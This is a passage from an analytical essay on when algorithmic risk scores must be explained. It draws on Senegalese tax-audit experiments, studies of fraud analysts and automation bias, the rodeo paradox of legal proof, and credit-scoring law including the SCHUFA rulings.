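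| Reopening a tax year (India) | Information suggesting untaxed income, and a chance to reply | It can be the starting information, if the taxpayer can answer it |
| Search of premises (Spain) | Entry that is useful, necessary and proportionate in this case | Background at most, once a judge has checked its source |
| Account block of up to 72 hours (Poland) | Information indicating possible tax fraud, and a need to act | It can be the main ground |
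| Longer account block (Poland) | A justified fear that the firm will not pay | Support for facts about the firm's finances |
| Assessment based on findings | Facts and legal rules that show what the person owes | Where to look |
| Assessment that uses a model's figure (Netherlands) | Data, choices and assumptions that the person can check | Part of the amount, if the authority can defend the model |
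| Penalty | Proof of the breach and, where the law requires it, of fault | Where to look |
| Prosecution (Germany) | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A lead for investigators, with no value as evidence |

The claim does not hold for tax assessments in general. It fails even in Austria, the country Staudinger and colleagues were writing about, if Zußner is right that the Federal Finance Court would establish the tax itself without making the authority explain its algorithm. The claim does hold where the prediction supplies the amount, as in an estimate based on similar firms, because the taxpayer must be able to dispute the calculation. Explaining a prediction also does not make it sufficient grounds for enforcement. Taberna La Montillana knew why the agency suspected it, but the Supreme Court found that reason too weak for a search.

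## Whether inspectors work better when told why a case was flagged

Tax law rarely requires an authority to tell its own auditors why a model picked a firm, but the authority may still want to if it leads to better audits. The Austrian auditors who asked for reasons evidently expected them to help, but that is weak evidence that they do, because an auditor can like having a reason and still find no more unpaid tax. To test this properly, an authority would give auditors the reasons for some cases but not others, and compare what the audits find.

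Senegal's tax authority tested this as part of a larger experiment. Inspectors chose about half of each year's audits, and most of the rest were selected by risk score.

### Inspectors and a risk score in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits chosen by the score than audits they had chosen themselves. It also reports that the score's audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

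Bachas and colleagues revised these figures from an earlier version of the abstract, which gave the gaps as 18 points and 89%. The first gap hardly changed, but the second shrank considerably. For every 100 francs of evasion found in the inspectors' own cases, the score's cases would have yielded 11 francs under the old figure and 53 under the new one. Neither the new abstract nor the project description published with the code in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, explains the change. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran that code for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. The published numbers therefore follow from the data and the code, but rerunning the code can't settle which way of analysing the data is best.

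Unlike the later versions, an older draft by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), *How to target enforcement at scale?*, found about the same evasion relative to firm size under both methods. It used incomplete results that inspectors had reported themselves, while the later versions use newly digitised records. In every version, inspectors carried out fewer of the score's cases, but the size of the gap in evasion remains uncertain.

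The score is easy to understand. It adds up ten warning signs over four years of tax declarations. Four of them are discrepancies between a firm's declarations and other records. Suppose a firm imports goods for 60 million CFA francs, pays 25 million in wages, and declares sales of only 70 million. Its known costs are 15 million higher than its declared sales, so it gets points. The other six are anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly may only mean the firm had a bad year.

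They chose this formula over machine learning partly so that inspectors could understand it and explain it to taxpayers. They seem to have lost little accuracy by doing so. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a random forest predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators. The 2025 abstract reports that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

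Opacity can't explain the score's poor showing. The authority sent inspectors a note on the indicators and held a workshop about them, which taught them how the score worked in general but not why it had picked a particular firm. Inspectors did not know the reasons for some desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. But according to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), every full audit chosen by the score, in which a team visits the firm, came with the three main reasons for choosing it. In the 2022 draft, inspectors were still 12 percentage points less likely to start these than the full audits they had chosen themselves. For desk audits, the gap was less than 2 points and could have been due to chance.

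### Why the score's cases did worse

Money is one likely reason that inspectors started fewer of the cases selected using the score. Senegalese inspectors receive a share of the fines they collect, and large firms usually owe larger fines. The firms inspectors chose had 50–80% more revenue than the firms selected using the score. Firms got points for declaring suspiciously little, so those with high scores often looked small on paper. An inspector with a long list and a job for life could leave those firms until the end of the year, and explaining the score would not have changed the incentive. But firm size was not the whole cause, because the difference in cases started appeared at almost every level of turnover.

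Inspectors also know things that are not in the data. Inspectors surveyed for *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018) said they often used private information to choose cases. For example, an inspector may have heard that a wholesaler has opened a second warehouse, which no customs record would show.

The way the authority assigned desk audits may have added to the gap. Inspectors picked some cases for themselves, presumably in trades they knew, but a computer randomly assigned them the cases selected by the risk score. An experiment in Peru suggests that results depend partly on who handles each case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) had an algorithm replace managers in assigning cases to analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency, and the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts,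 but the algorithm did not.

The score did much better when outside evidence about a firm was available. About 28% of Senegalese taxpayers appear in customs records, government payments or other firms' reports. In the 2022 draft, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start full audits selected by the score than those they had selected themselves when the firm had no such records, but only about 1 point less likely when it did. Among the audits they started, the score's selections were about 10 points more likely than the inspectors' own to end in a demand for tax when the firm had outside records, and 11 points less likely when it had none. An inspector who reads "sales below imports" can prove it from the customs file, but one who reads "low profit margin" still has most of the investigating to do.

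Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), however, found that officials in Senegal did worse than algorithms at valuing property for tax. According to an earlier World Bank account, the researchers tried the methods in 96 neighbourhoods of Dakar with about 40,000 plots. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials set the values themselves. In the other half, they recorded 18 visible features, such as balconies and fences, and a formula combined these with location and built area. The simplest formula used only location and built area, which the researchers could get without sending anyone to the property.

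Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the officials' weaker results to limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. The two Senegalese studies are compatible because local knowledge is more useful for inspecting firms than for valuing houses. A house's size and location account for much of its value and are visible from a satellite, but a firm that evades tax hides the information the inspector needs.

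### What happened when inspectors got the reasons

The desk audits in the Senegalese experiment bear most directly on explanations. The authority assigned each case at random to one of three groups. Inspectors got no extra information in the first group and the three most important risk indicators from the score in the second. In the third, they got those indicators plus a spreadsheet with four years of the firm's declarations and outside records. Bachas's survey had found that inspectors had trouble accessing such linked data, so the spreadsheet should have saved them work.

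The authority did this for all desk audits, whether inspectors had picked them or they had been selected using the score. That is a good design for measuring the value of information, but it makes it harder to tell whether knowing the reason for a selection helps. The three indicators explain the selection only in cases selected using the score. If an inspector picked a restaurant because of a rumour, the indicators are a second opinion.

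The 2022 draft has the larger sample, covering audits from 2018 to 2020, but it combines the two groups that got information. Inspectors were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start a desk audit with the information than without it. The margin of error puts the increase between about 0.7 and 6.3 points. Inspectors had started only about 22% of the desk audits on the programme, so 3.5 points is a fair improvement.

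Telling inspectors why a firm was flagged made no visible difference to what they found once they had started an audit. The chance that an audit ended in a demand rose by 0.4 percentage points, the amount in the first notice to the firm fell by about 5%, and evasion as a share of turnover stayed the same. But these estimates are imprecise. The true effect on the amount could be anything from a 28% fall to a 25% rise, so giving reasons could still help a good deal or do harm.

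The total number of demands can also rise even if the share of audits ending in a demand stays the same. Suppose inspectors have 1,000 desk audits on their lists and start 220 without the information and 255 with it. If 55% end in a demand either way, the inspectors issue 121 demands without the information and 140 with it. Whether the authority gains those 19 demands overall depends on what the inspectors would otherwise have been doing. Of the desk audits they started, 73% were not on any list. Those audits were about 21 points less likely to end in a demand than the ones inspectors had put on the programme, so replacing a few of them would probably have been worthwhile.

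The 2021 draft covers fewer audits but separates the indicators from the data. The table gives the estimated effects compared with no information. For the score's cases, each effect is the sum of two of the draft's estimates.

| | Inspector's choice, indicators only | Inspector's choice, indicators and data | Score's choice, indicators only | Score's choice, indicators and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
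| Chance of starting the audit | +0.1 points | +6.9 points | +1.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Amount in the first notice | −46% | −38% | +21% | −5% |
| Evasion found, as a share of turnover | −14.0 points | −6.8 points | −0.6 points | −3.9 points |

The third column comes closest to testing whether it helps to tell inspectors why a case was flagged. All three effects are small or very uncertain. The extra starts seem to come mainly from the data, which is plausible because a spreadsheet saves an inspector an afternoon of collecting records and a list of three indicators does not. However, no group got the data without the indicators, so the experiment can't show whether the spreadsheet would have worked as well alone.

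The 14-point fall in the first column is the only effect in the table that the draft marks as statistically significant, but it is more likely to be noise than a real effect. The estimates for the amounts and the evasion rest on only 187 audits from seven tax offices, and the overall effect on evasion was close to zero in the larger 2022 sample. A real effect would be troubling, because it would mean that inspectors who chose a firm for their own reasons, then read the reasons for the score, found less evasion than inspectors left to themselves. This might happen if an inspector dropped a sound hunch about a second warehouse to look into a low profit margin. An Austrian auditor described a similar temptation.

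Bachas and colleagues also describe these results as preliminary, and the two drafts differ on what the groups received. In the 2022 draft, one group gets only the data and the other only the indicators. The registration, Bachas's slides and the 2021 draft all describe the design set out above, so the 2022 wording is probably a mistake.

The most serious gap is in the evidence on audit time. The researchers planned to measure how long audits took, and an explanation that cut an audit from five days to three would be valuable even if the inspector found the same amount. The 2021 draft reports an average of 41 days on cases the inspectors chose and 19 on cases selected by the score, but it does not separate the cases that came with reasons from those that did not. In an abstract on the Norwegian School of Economics website, Brockmeyer also describes the audits selected by the score as faster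 and less demanding of staff. They may have been faster because the score saved work, or because inspectors put less effort into cases they had not chosen.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

A field experiment measures real audits, but nobody knows how much evasion the inspectors missed. Experiments on past cases with known outcomes let researchers check each decision.

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, ran an experiment with professional fraud analysts who review online purchases. The analysts had to decide whether real past transactions were fraudulent. At first they saw only the transaction data. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage they saw the data, the score and an explanation from one of three methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter).

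The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy. This pattern is consistent with the idea that people examine the evidence less when they see only a score, and that giving them reasons partly corrects this. The results could be used to argue for adding explanations to scores, or for not using the model at all.

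A follow-up study weakens both arguments. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. It found no evidence that analysts did better with any of the three explanation methods than without one. Since the task and the methods were largely the same, the earlier result seems to have depended on details of the setup. Either study's findings may not hold for tax, because auditing a tax return differs from checking an online purchase much more than the two experiments differed from each other.

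The difference in time matters most. A fraud analyst spends minutes on a purchase and sees little beyond what is on the screen. The joinery's auditor has months, and can ask for time sheets and walk through the workshop. A misleading explanation would probably do less harm there, because the auditor has many chances to discover that it is wrong. A good explanation could also help more, since it saves days rather than seconds. Neither experiment could have detected that kind of gain. Both resemble the first review of a benefit claim much more closely than an audit, and officials in the Dutch childcare case did that first review without being told why a claim was flagged.

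### Whether officials follow advice too readily

Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on a system's advice despite contrary information in front of them. If officials do this, a human check on flags is worth little, and the question is whether telling them why a case was flagged improves the check.

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, tested this with decisions of the kind governments make. Some participants decided without help, some had suggestions from business rules they could understand, and some had suggestions from machine learning. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Participants made more correct decisions with an algorithm's help than without. Explainable suggestions, combined with experience, helped them notice the wrong ones, but even experienced participants missed some.

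This is modest support for the view that officials should know why a case was flagged. Experience matters because an auditor who knows what the joinery's new machine does can dismiss a warning about low personnel costs, while a trainee may take the same warning as confirmation.

Reasons may also affect which advice people accept. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias by comparing how closely people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. In the second, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or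 an expert. The paper calls this selective adherence.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last, and it may not apply in countries that have had no such scandal. The experiments also do not show whether people trust algorithms the right amount, since people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still rely too much on both.

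None of the three experiments varied whether people got an explanation, so they don't show how explanations affect selective adherence. An explanation could make officials rely less on a stereotype. An official who learns that a foreign-born owner was flagged because of an unpaid invoice, for example, might think about the invoice instead of the owner's origin. An explanation could also give officials a respectable reason to act on the stereotype, as a residence check might have done in the Dutch case. Much would depend on whether the explanation included the sensitive fact or only facts correlated with it.

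Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. *Routinized Deference (2025)* uses national records of American child protection cases from 2010 to 2023 to compare changes in places that adopted predictive screening with changes in places that had not. Screening did not lead to more investigations, but caseworkers confirmed abuse or neglect in a substantially smaller share of them. The proposed cause is that caseworkers under time pressure rely on the tool's recommendation and spend less effort analysing the case. That is plausible, but the share would also fall if the tool sent caseworkers to the wrong families. The study did not test whether explanations would have helped, and overworked caseworkers might not have read them.

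### Keeping the reason from the reviewer

If knowing why a case was flagged can sway an official, an authority might do better to withhold the reason. The official would then review the whole file and form an independent view. If that view matched the model's prediction, that would be stronger evidence than if the official had only checked the model's three points.

The authority in Senegal did something like this. It labelled both the score's cases and the random ones as products of the "new method", though inspectors could still tell these from their own cases. Among the desk audits that inspectors started, the score's cases were 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' own to end in a demand, and the random cases were 15 points less likely. The score's cases were therefore about 7 points more likely than the random ones to end in a demand. Because the two kinds had the same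 label, inspectors can't have produced that gap by deliberately working harder on one of them. However, the blinding was imperfect for cases that came with indicators. Random firms had far lower risk scores, so an inspector who saw few or no warning signs could guess that the case was random.

Hiding only the reason for a flag is a much weaker measure than hiding whether a case was flagged. If officials know that a fraud model flagged every case they receive, they suspect each person before they open the file, and without the reason they cannot test that suspicion. The Dutch childcare reviewers were in roughly this position.

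To hide the flag itself, an authority has to mix in cases the model did not pick, and these use up audits. In the invented example, 400 of 1,000 flagged returns contain errors. If the authority adds 100 random returns, auditors find about 405 errors in 1,100 audits, and the hit rate only falls from 40% to 37%. But an auditor who assumes every case was flagged will be right 91% of the time, so the flag is barely hidden. Adding 1,000 random returns would leave auditors unsure, but the hit rate would drop to 22.5%, and 950 more honest taxpayers would be audited. The method suits quick file reviews that nobody outside the office notices better than it suits visits to firms.

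Withholding the reason for a flag also deprives inspectors of leads. The Austrian centre compares a company with its competitors, which an auditor cannot do from the company's own books. When the warning sign is in someone else's records, such as a supplier's VAT return, an auditor who isn't told the reason may never look there.

An authority could get some of both benefits by having auditors read the file before they see the model's reasons. The joinery's auditor would first write down what to examine, perhaps cash purchases and travel expenses, then open the explanation, see the low personnel costs, and add the payroll to the list. The first list would record what the auditor had noticed unaided, and would make it harder to abandon a good idea just because it was missing from the explanation. The authority could also use these lists to check whether explanations add anything. If auditors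 nearly always had the payroll on their list already, the explanation program would be a waste of money. This procedure would add an hour or so per case, which is small for a company audit but probably too much for someone who reviews sixty benefit claims a day.

A tax authority could compare these arrangements by giving auditors no reasons in one group of cases, reasons from the start in a second, and reasons after a first reading in a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 45%, the test would need about 1,500 audits in each group, or 4,500 in all, far more than Senegal had. A small tax administration would take years to complete that many. Germany audited about 4,500 firms every nine days in 2018.

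## What a score must explain in legal proof and in commercial decisions

The fraud analysts in those experiments could reject a purchase without proving anything to the buyer, but a tax auditor has to prove what the joinery owes. Both might use the same kind of model. If the need for reasons depends on what people do with the score rather than on the model, a payment company may rely on an opaque score that a tax authority can't use as proof.

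### When blocking a payment pays

Suppose a payment company's model gives each purchase a probability p of being fraudulent. Blocking an honest purchase costs the company c in lost fees and annoyed customers, and letting a fraud through costs it L. Blocking therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and not blocking has one of p × L. Blocking is cheaper when

p > c / (c + L)

With c = €5 and L = €100, the limit is 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the company blocks 20 purchases and only one is fraudulent, it loses 19 × €5 = €95 on the 19 honest customers and saves €100, for a net gain of €5.

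The company doesn't need to know why a purchase scored 5%, but it does need about 5% of purchases with that score to be fraudulent. If the true share is 4%, blocking 100 of them costs €480 and saves only €400. A score that only ranks cases, like the Austrian VAT score, could not be used in this formula.

The formula also leaves out costs to anyone other than the company. If a blocked customer misses a flight and loses €60, counting that loss raises c to €65 and the limit to about 39%. The company has a commercial reason to count it only if customers can leave or cause it trouble.

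A tax authority can choose audits in much the same way. Suppose an audit costs the authority €2,000 and the firm €1,000, and an audit of a wrong return brings in €10,000 on average. An audit is then financially worthwhile if the probability that the return is wrong is above 20%, or above 30% if the authority also counts the firm's costs. The invented model's hit rate of 40% is above both thresholds, and the authority can work this out without knowing why the model flagged any particular return.

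### The rodeo with too few tickets

The same formula can describe legal proof. Let c be the harm of making an honest person pay, and L the harm of letting a debtor off. If these are equal, the limit is 50%, roughly the "more likely than not" standard of English and American civil courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the limit is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts would then differ from payment companies only in how they weigh mistakes, and an accurate enough score could prove a case by itself.

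The philosopher L. J. Cohen attacked this idea in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and no ticket or witness can show whether he paid. The probability that he didn't is 50.1%, so he loses under the formula. All 1,000 spectators would lose the same way, including the 499 who paid. Most people think the organisers should not win, and many still think so if 950 of the 1,000 got in free.

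Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what is wrong with the organisers' evidence. David Kaye, a legal scholar, gave a practical answer in 1979. If a plaintiff offers nothing better than a headcount, the court may wonder why, and that doubt lowers the probability that the claim is true. This answer works for organisers who could have kept ticket stubs, but less well when better evidence never existed.

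Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person should have a suitable causal link to what they did. A truthful witness reports seeing the man climb the fence because he climbed it, but the headcount has no comparable link to him. Martin Smith, another philosopher, considers whether an error in the evidence would need explaining. A mistaken witness would need an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but none would be needed if the man turned out to be one of the 499 who paid.

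David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a third account in 2012. They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the defendant had behaved differently. If he had paid, the witness would probably not have said that he climbed the fence, but the headcount would have been almost the same. They connect this to incentives, because if courts held spectators liable on the headcount, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from a lawsuit, and people would have less reason to buy one.

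The main reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who defends many uses of generalisations, points out that testimony also depends on them, since a court believes a witness partly because people in her position are usually right. If such witnesses are right 80% of the time and headcounts 95%, a court that accepts only witnesses will make 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, while one that accepts headcounts will make 50. The extra 150 mistakes are hard to justify to the people wronged by them on the grounds that testimony is better evidence.

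Schauer's reply shows that courts can't reject a score just because it is statistical, but the reply doesn't address the incentive problem, which gets worse as courts rely more on evidence that a defendant's own conduct can't change.

### A score built from similar firms

Suppose a tax authority skipped its audits and billed each of the 1,000 firms that the invented model flags €5,000. The 400 firms with errors owe €12,500 each, so the authority would collect exactly the €5 million it is owed. A result like this would be close to ideal for a payment company, but here 600 honest firms would have paid €3 million in tax that other firms owed, and the 400 firms with errors would have paid less than half of what they owe.

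With a more accurate model, fewer honest firms would pay, but each one that did would be in the same position as the spectator with a ticket.

Unlike the headcount, the joinery's score depends partly on the owner's conduct, as a witness's report does. In the earlier example, the firm scored 0.70 because of its low personnel costs and its crowded address. If the owner had put the four men on the payroll, his personnel costs would have looked normal and the score would have been 0.20. The address is more like a seat at the rodeo, because he would share it with the same companies whether or not he paid his tax.

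An explanation of the score is useful here in a way that it isn't for the payment company. Unlike the 0.70 alone, it shows which part of the score might be a trace of evasion and which part only puts the firm in a suspicious group.

The incentive argument also gives authorities a reason to prefer inputs that an owner can change by complying. For example, he can lower his score by declaring his workers if the model uses declared wages, but not if it uses his birthplace.

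### Advertisers and lenders

Commercial decisions vary widely in their effects. An online shop may advertise garden furniture to people whom a model picked for reasons nobody knows. If the model is wrong, the shop wastes a fraction of a cent and someone sees an irrelevant advertisement, so it would be silly to require reasons. Requiring them makes more sense for advertisements for homes and jobs, because people who never see them can lose a real opportunity. In 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that the company's advertising system discriminated in who saw housing advertisements.

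Lenders use the cost formula too. If a bank earns €400 on a repaid loan and loses €3,000 on a default, it should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 400/3,400, or about 12%. Most of the people just above that limit would have repaid. Yet lawmakers in Europe and North America require lenders to give reasons for these decisions.

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation expressly rules out failure to reach a qualifying score as a stated reason.

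The official commentary on the regulation explains how a lender can derive reasons from a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. It may instead use the average of all applicants, and this choice can change which reasons it reports, just as the choice of reference group can change a SHAP explanation. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender may also write just "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the notice can give the applicant little idea of what to do.

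In a 2022 circular on complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to a model it doesn't understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender can't just tick the nearest box on the sample form if that box doesn't match the real reason. For example, if a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inaccurate. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the ban on citing only a score would remain because it is in the regulation itself.

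A lender that refuses an application owes the same notice whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision. The type of model affects only how hard it is to comply. The American rules also cover business loans, with lighter requirements, so a US joinery could ask why a bank refused to finance a new machine.

### The loan that SCHUFA would not explain

In Europe, the leading case began with a woman who applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, gave the bank a poor score, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which facts it had used or how much weight each had, because it regarded those as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its clients made the decisions.

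If the bank made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain it to her, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract (CJEU, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. EU data protection law restricts such automated decisions and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in them.

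Someone who sees a flag as only a lead could object that the ruling treats a preparatory step as a decision. The judges considered that objection and thought that accepting it would let companies get around the law. Their reasoning fits the Dutch childcare case well, because a flag there led straight to suspended payments. It fits an ordinary audit less well, because the tax bill depends on what the auditor finds. Data protection law also lets governments authorise automated decisions and restrict access to information for tax purposes. The law protects people rather than companies, so the joinery can't rely on the ruling if it is a limited company.

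The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The scoring company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy, although her actual score had led to the refusal.

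An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the woman needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU judges instead ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

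The judges also held that a complicated process does not excuse a company from explaining it. A company that explains an opaque model through an approximation therefore takes a legal risk, because it may describe principles that the model did not apply. Nor can a company decide alone to withhold the information as a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

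### What an 85.96% score had to come with

The first woman's case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025. According to the trade news site PPC Land, her score was 85.96% in a model SCHUFA had made specially for the bank's riskier loans. If the score is read as a probability of repayment, about 86 in 100 similar borrowers would be expected to repay. It counted as "significantly increased to high risk", although she had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments.

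Refusing her at a default probability of 14% would have been sensible under the invented bank's limit of 12%. The court, however, held that SCHUFA had to explain how it reached her score, and did not consider whether refusing her was profitable. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, also reports that abstract or general information was not enough.

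According to PPC Land's account of the ruling, SCHUFA must name the kinds of personal data it used, rank them by influence, and explain why they help to predict repayment. It must also explain whether her neighbourhood counted, how changes in the data would have altered the score, and why 85.96% meant high risk. It can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret.

That last exception matters because the choice of comparison group can change the result substantially. For the joinery, changing the group more than doubled the estimate of unrecorded wages. A borrower who can't learn whom SCHUFA compared her with may understand every factor on the list and still be unable to tell whether the comparison was fair.

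The court ordered Hesse's data protection regulator to act against SCHUFA, but let the regulator choose how and allowed appeals. Meanwhile, SCHUFA had announced a new score that used 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points so that people could calculate their own scores. This undermined its claim that secrecy was essential. The new score is also roughly what Rudin recommends, but SCHUFA's decision to adopt it after years of lawsuits doesn't show that it predicts as well as the old one.

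### When a bank relies on the score

The EU rulings depend on how heavily a bank relies on the score, and German courts have disagreed about how to establish that. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, the Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth, 2025) presumed that a business which pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone proves otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich rejected such general presumptions. They wanted specific proof that the score had determined the decision in question, partly because banks must also consider factors such as income.

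In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases brought by people who wanted more information from SCHUFA, and sent the cases back to Dresden for new hearings, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the deciding question is whether the business's contract decision depends decisively on the score. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, writes that the court also specified what the people concerned must show.

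This strongly supports the idea that the need for reasons depends on how a score is used. The same score, from the same model, requires an explanation when a bank treats it as decisive and may not when the bank gives it a minor role. But under this test, the applicant may have to prove how the bank used the score, which only the bank knows. PayTechLaw advises banks that want to stay outside the rule to document an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting part, possibly with a human involved. A bank could do this honestly, or it could have an employee simply follow the score and record the decision as an overall assessment. Bayreuth's presumption seems fairer because the bank can easily produce evidence that the applicant can't get.

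### One fraud prediction and three users

In accounting fraud detection, different users can be compared while the model stays the same. In *Using Interpretable Machine Learning for Accounting Fraud Detection*, Lösse and Weißenberger (2023) compare three groups who might use a model that predicts from a company's published accounts whether those accounts are false. Statutory auditors are private accountants who check a company's accounts because the law requires it. Enforcement bodies, such as Germany's financial regulator BaFin, re-examine some of the audited accounts. Investors decide whether to buy the shares.

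| User | Use of the prediction | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory auditor | Planning the audit of one client | The factors behind this company's prediction, in a form the auditor can document |
| Enforcement body | Giving risky companies a higher chance of selection for a routine examination | Possibly none |
| Enforcement body | Opening a special examination because of a specific suspicion | Specific indications about this company |
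| Private investor | Avoiding a share | Possibly none |
| Institutional investor or short seller | Judging whether the accounts are plausible, or betting against the share | The factors behind this company's prediction |

Auditors have the strictest requirements. Under international auditing standards, a risk assessment alone is not audit evidence, so the auditor must find out what causes the risk and plan checks that address it. Others must later be able to follow the auditor's reasoning from the files. If a model gives a risk score of 90% without an explanation, the auditor has nothing to test and very little to document.

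For investors, Lösse and Weißenberger cite an earlier estimate that missing a fraud costs 20 to 30 times as much as wrongly avoiding an honest company. With those ratios, the payment company's formula gives limits of 1/21 and 1/31, or about 4.8% and 3.2%, on the probability of fraud. An investor should therefore avoid a company above the limit, even if it is probably honest. The investor has thousands of other shares to choose from and doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

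The enforcement body shows most clearly that the need for an explanation depends on the task as well as on the model's opacity. It can use an unexplained prediction to choose companies for routine examinations, if there aren't too many false positives, but it needs specific indications to open a special examination.

Lösse and Weißenberger derived these needs from laws, professional standards and earlier research. They did not test whether explanations helped auditors or investors make better decisions. They also give a reason to check which factors a model relies on, whatever its use. Fraudulent companies tend to overstate their profits, so a model may learn to treat high profits as a sign of fraud and flag successful companies. An investor who can see the factors might notice this.

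Lösse and Weißenberger mention the property company Adler Group, which could not find an auditor after BaFin announced errors in its accounts. One accounting firm does little harm by turning down a client, but if every firm used the same fraud model and avoided the companies it flagged, a company flagged by mistake might be unable to get the audit that the law requires.

### An insurer and a grant-maker

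Four features seem to increase how much explanation a score needs: coercion, the lack of an alternative, a burden of proof on the side that uses the score, and the other side's right to contest the result. A tax assessment usually has all four, while an advertiser's score has none.

Suppose the joinery's workshop burns down and its insurer's model rates the €300,000 claim as probably fraudulent. The insurer can send an investigator without explaining the score. If it refuses to pay, however, the owner is in much the same position as a taxpayer with a large bill. The insurer has no official powers, but he may need the money to save the firm and cannot get it from another insurer. If he sues under the contract, he would normally have to prove the fire and the loss, while the insurer would have to prove that he set the fire or inflated the claim. The insurer might prove this with a forged receipt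 for a saw, but not with a model's comparison of him with other claimants.

The same insurer could have relied on a score with much less explanation when the customer first asked for a quote, because he could have gone to another insurer. He would lose that freedom if all insurers bought the same score. The explanation owed therefore depends on features of the decision, such as whether the customer can go elsewhere, and a private company can owe almost as much explanation as the state.

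Suppose a public body has money to help 200 small firms buy energy-saving machines, and 1,000 apply. A model ranks the applications by how much energy each project should save. The joinery comes 640th and gets no grant. Two of the four features are missing, because nobody has taken anything from the joinery and applicants normally have to make their own case. There may be no other grant to apply for. Whether the owner can contest the refusal depends on the country and the programme.

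Judged by the four features, the grant-maker needs to explain less than the insurer that refuses a claim. But most people would still expect it to explain more than an advertiser, even where applicants have no legal right to contest the result, because it distributes public money and has to treat applicants equally. The four features don't cover either point. The owner should at least be able to learn the criteria and how his project did on each. Otherwise he can't tell whether the grant-maker applied the same standard to the firm in 200th place.

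The requirement rises again if the joinery wins a €20,000 grant and the body later demands it back because a model flagged its invoices as suspicious. By then the owner has spent the grant on a machine, and the body needs evidence about those invoices to reclaim the money from him.
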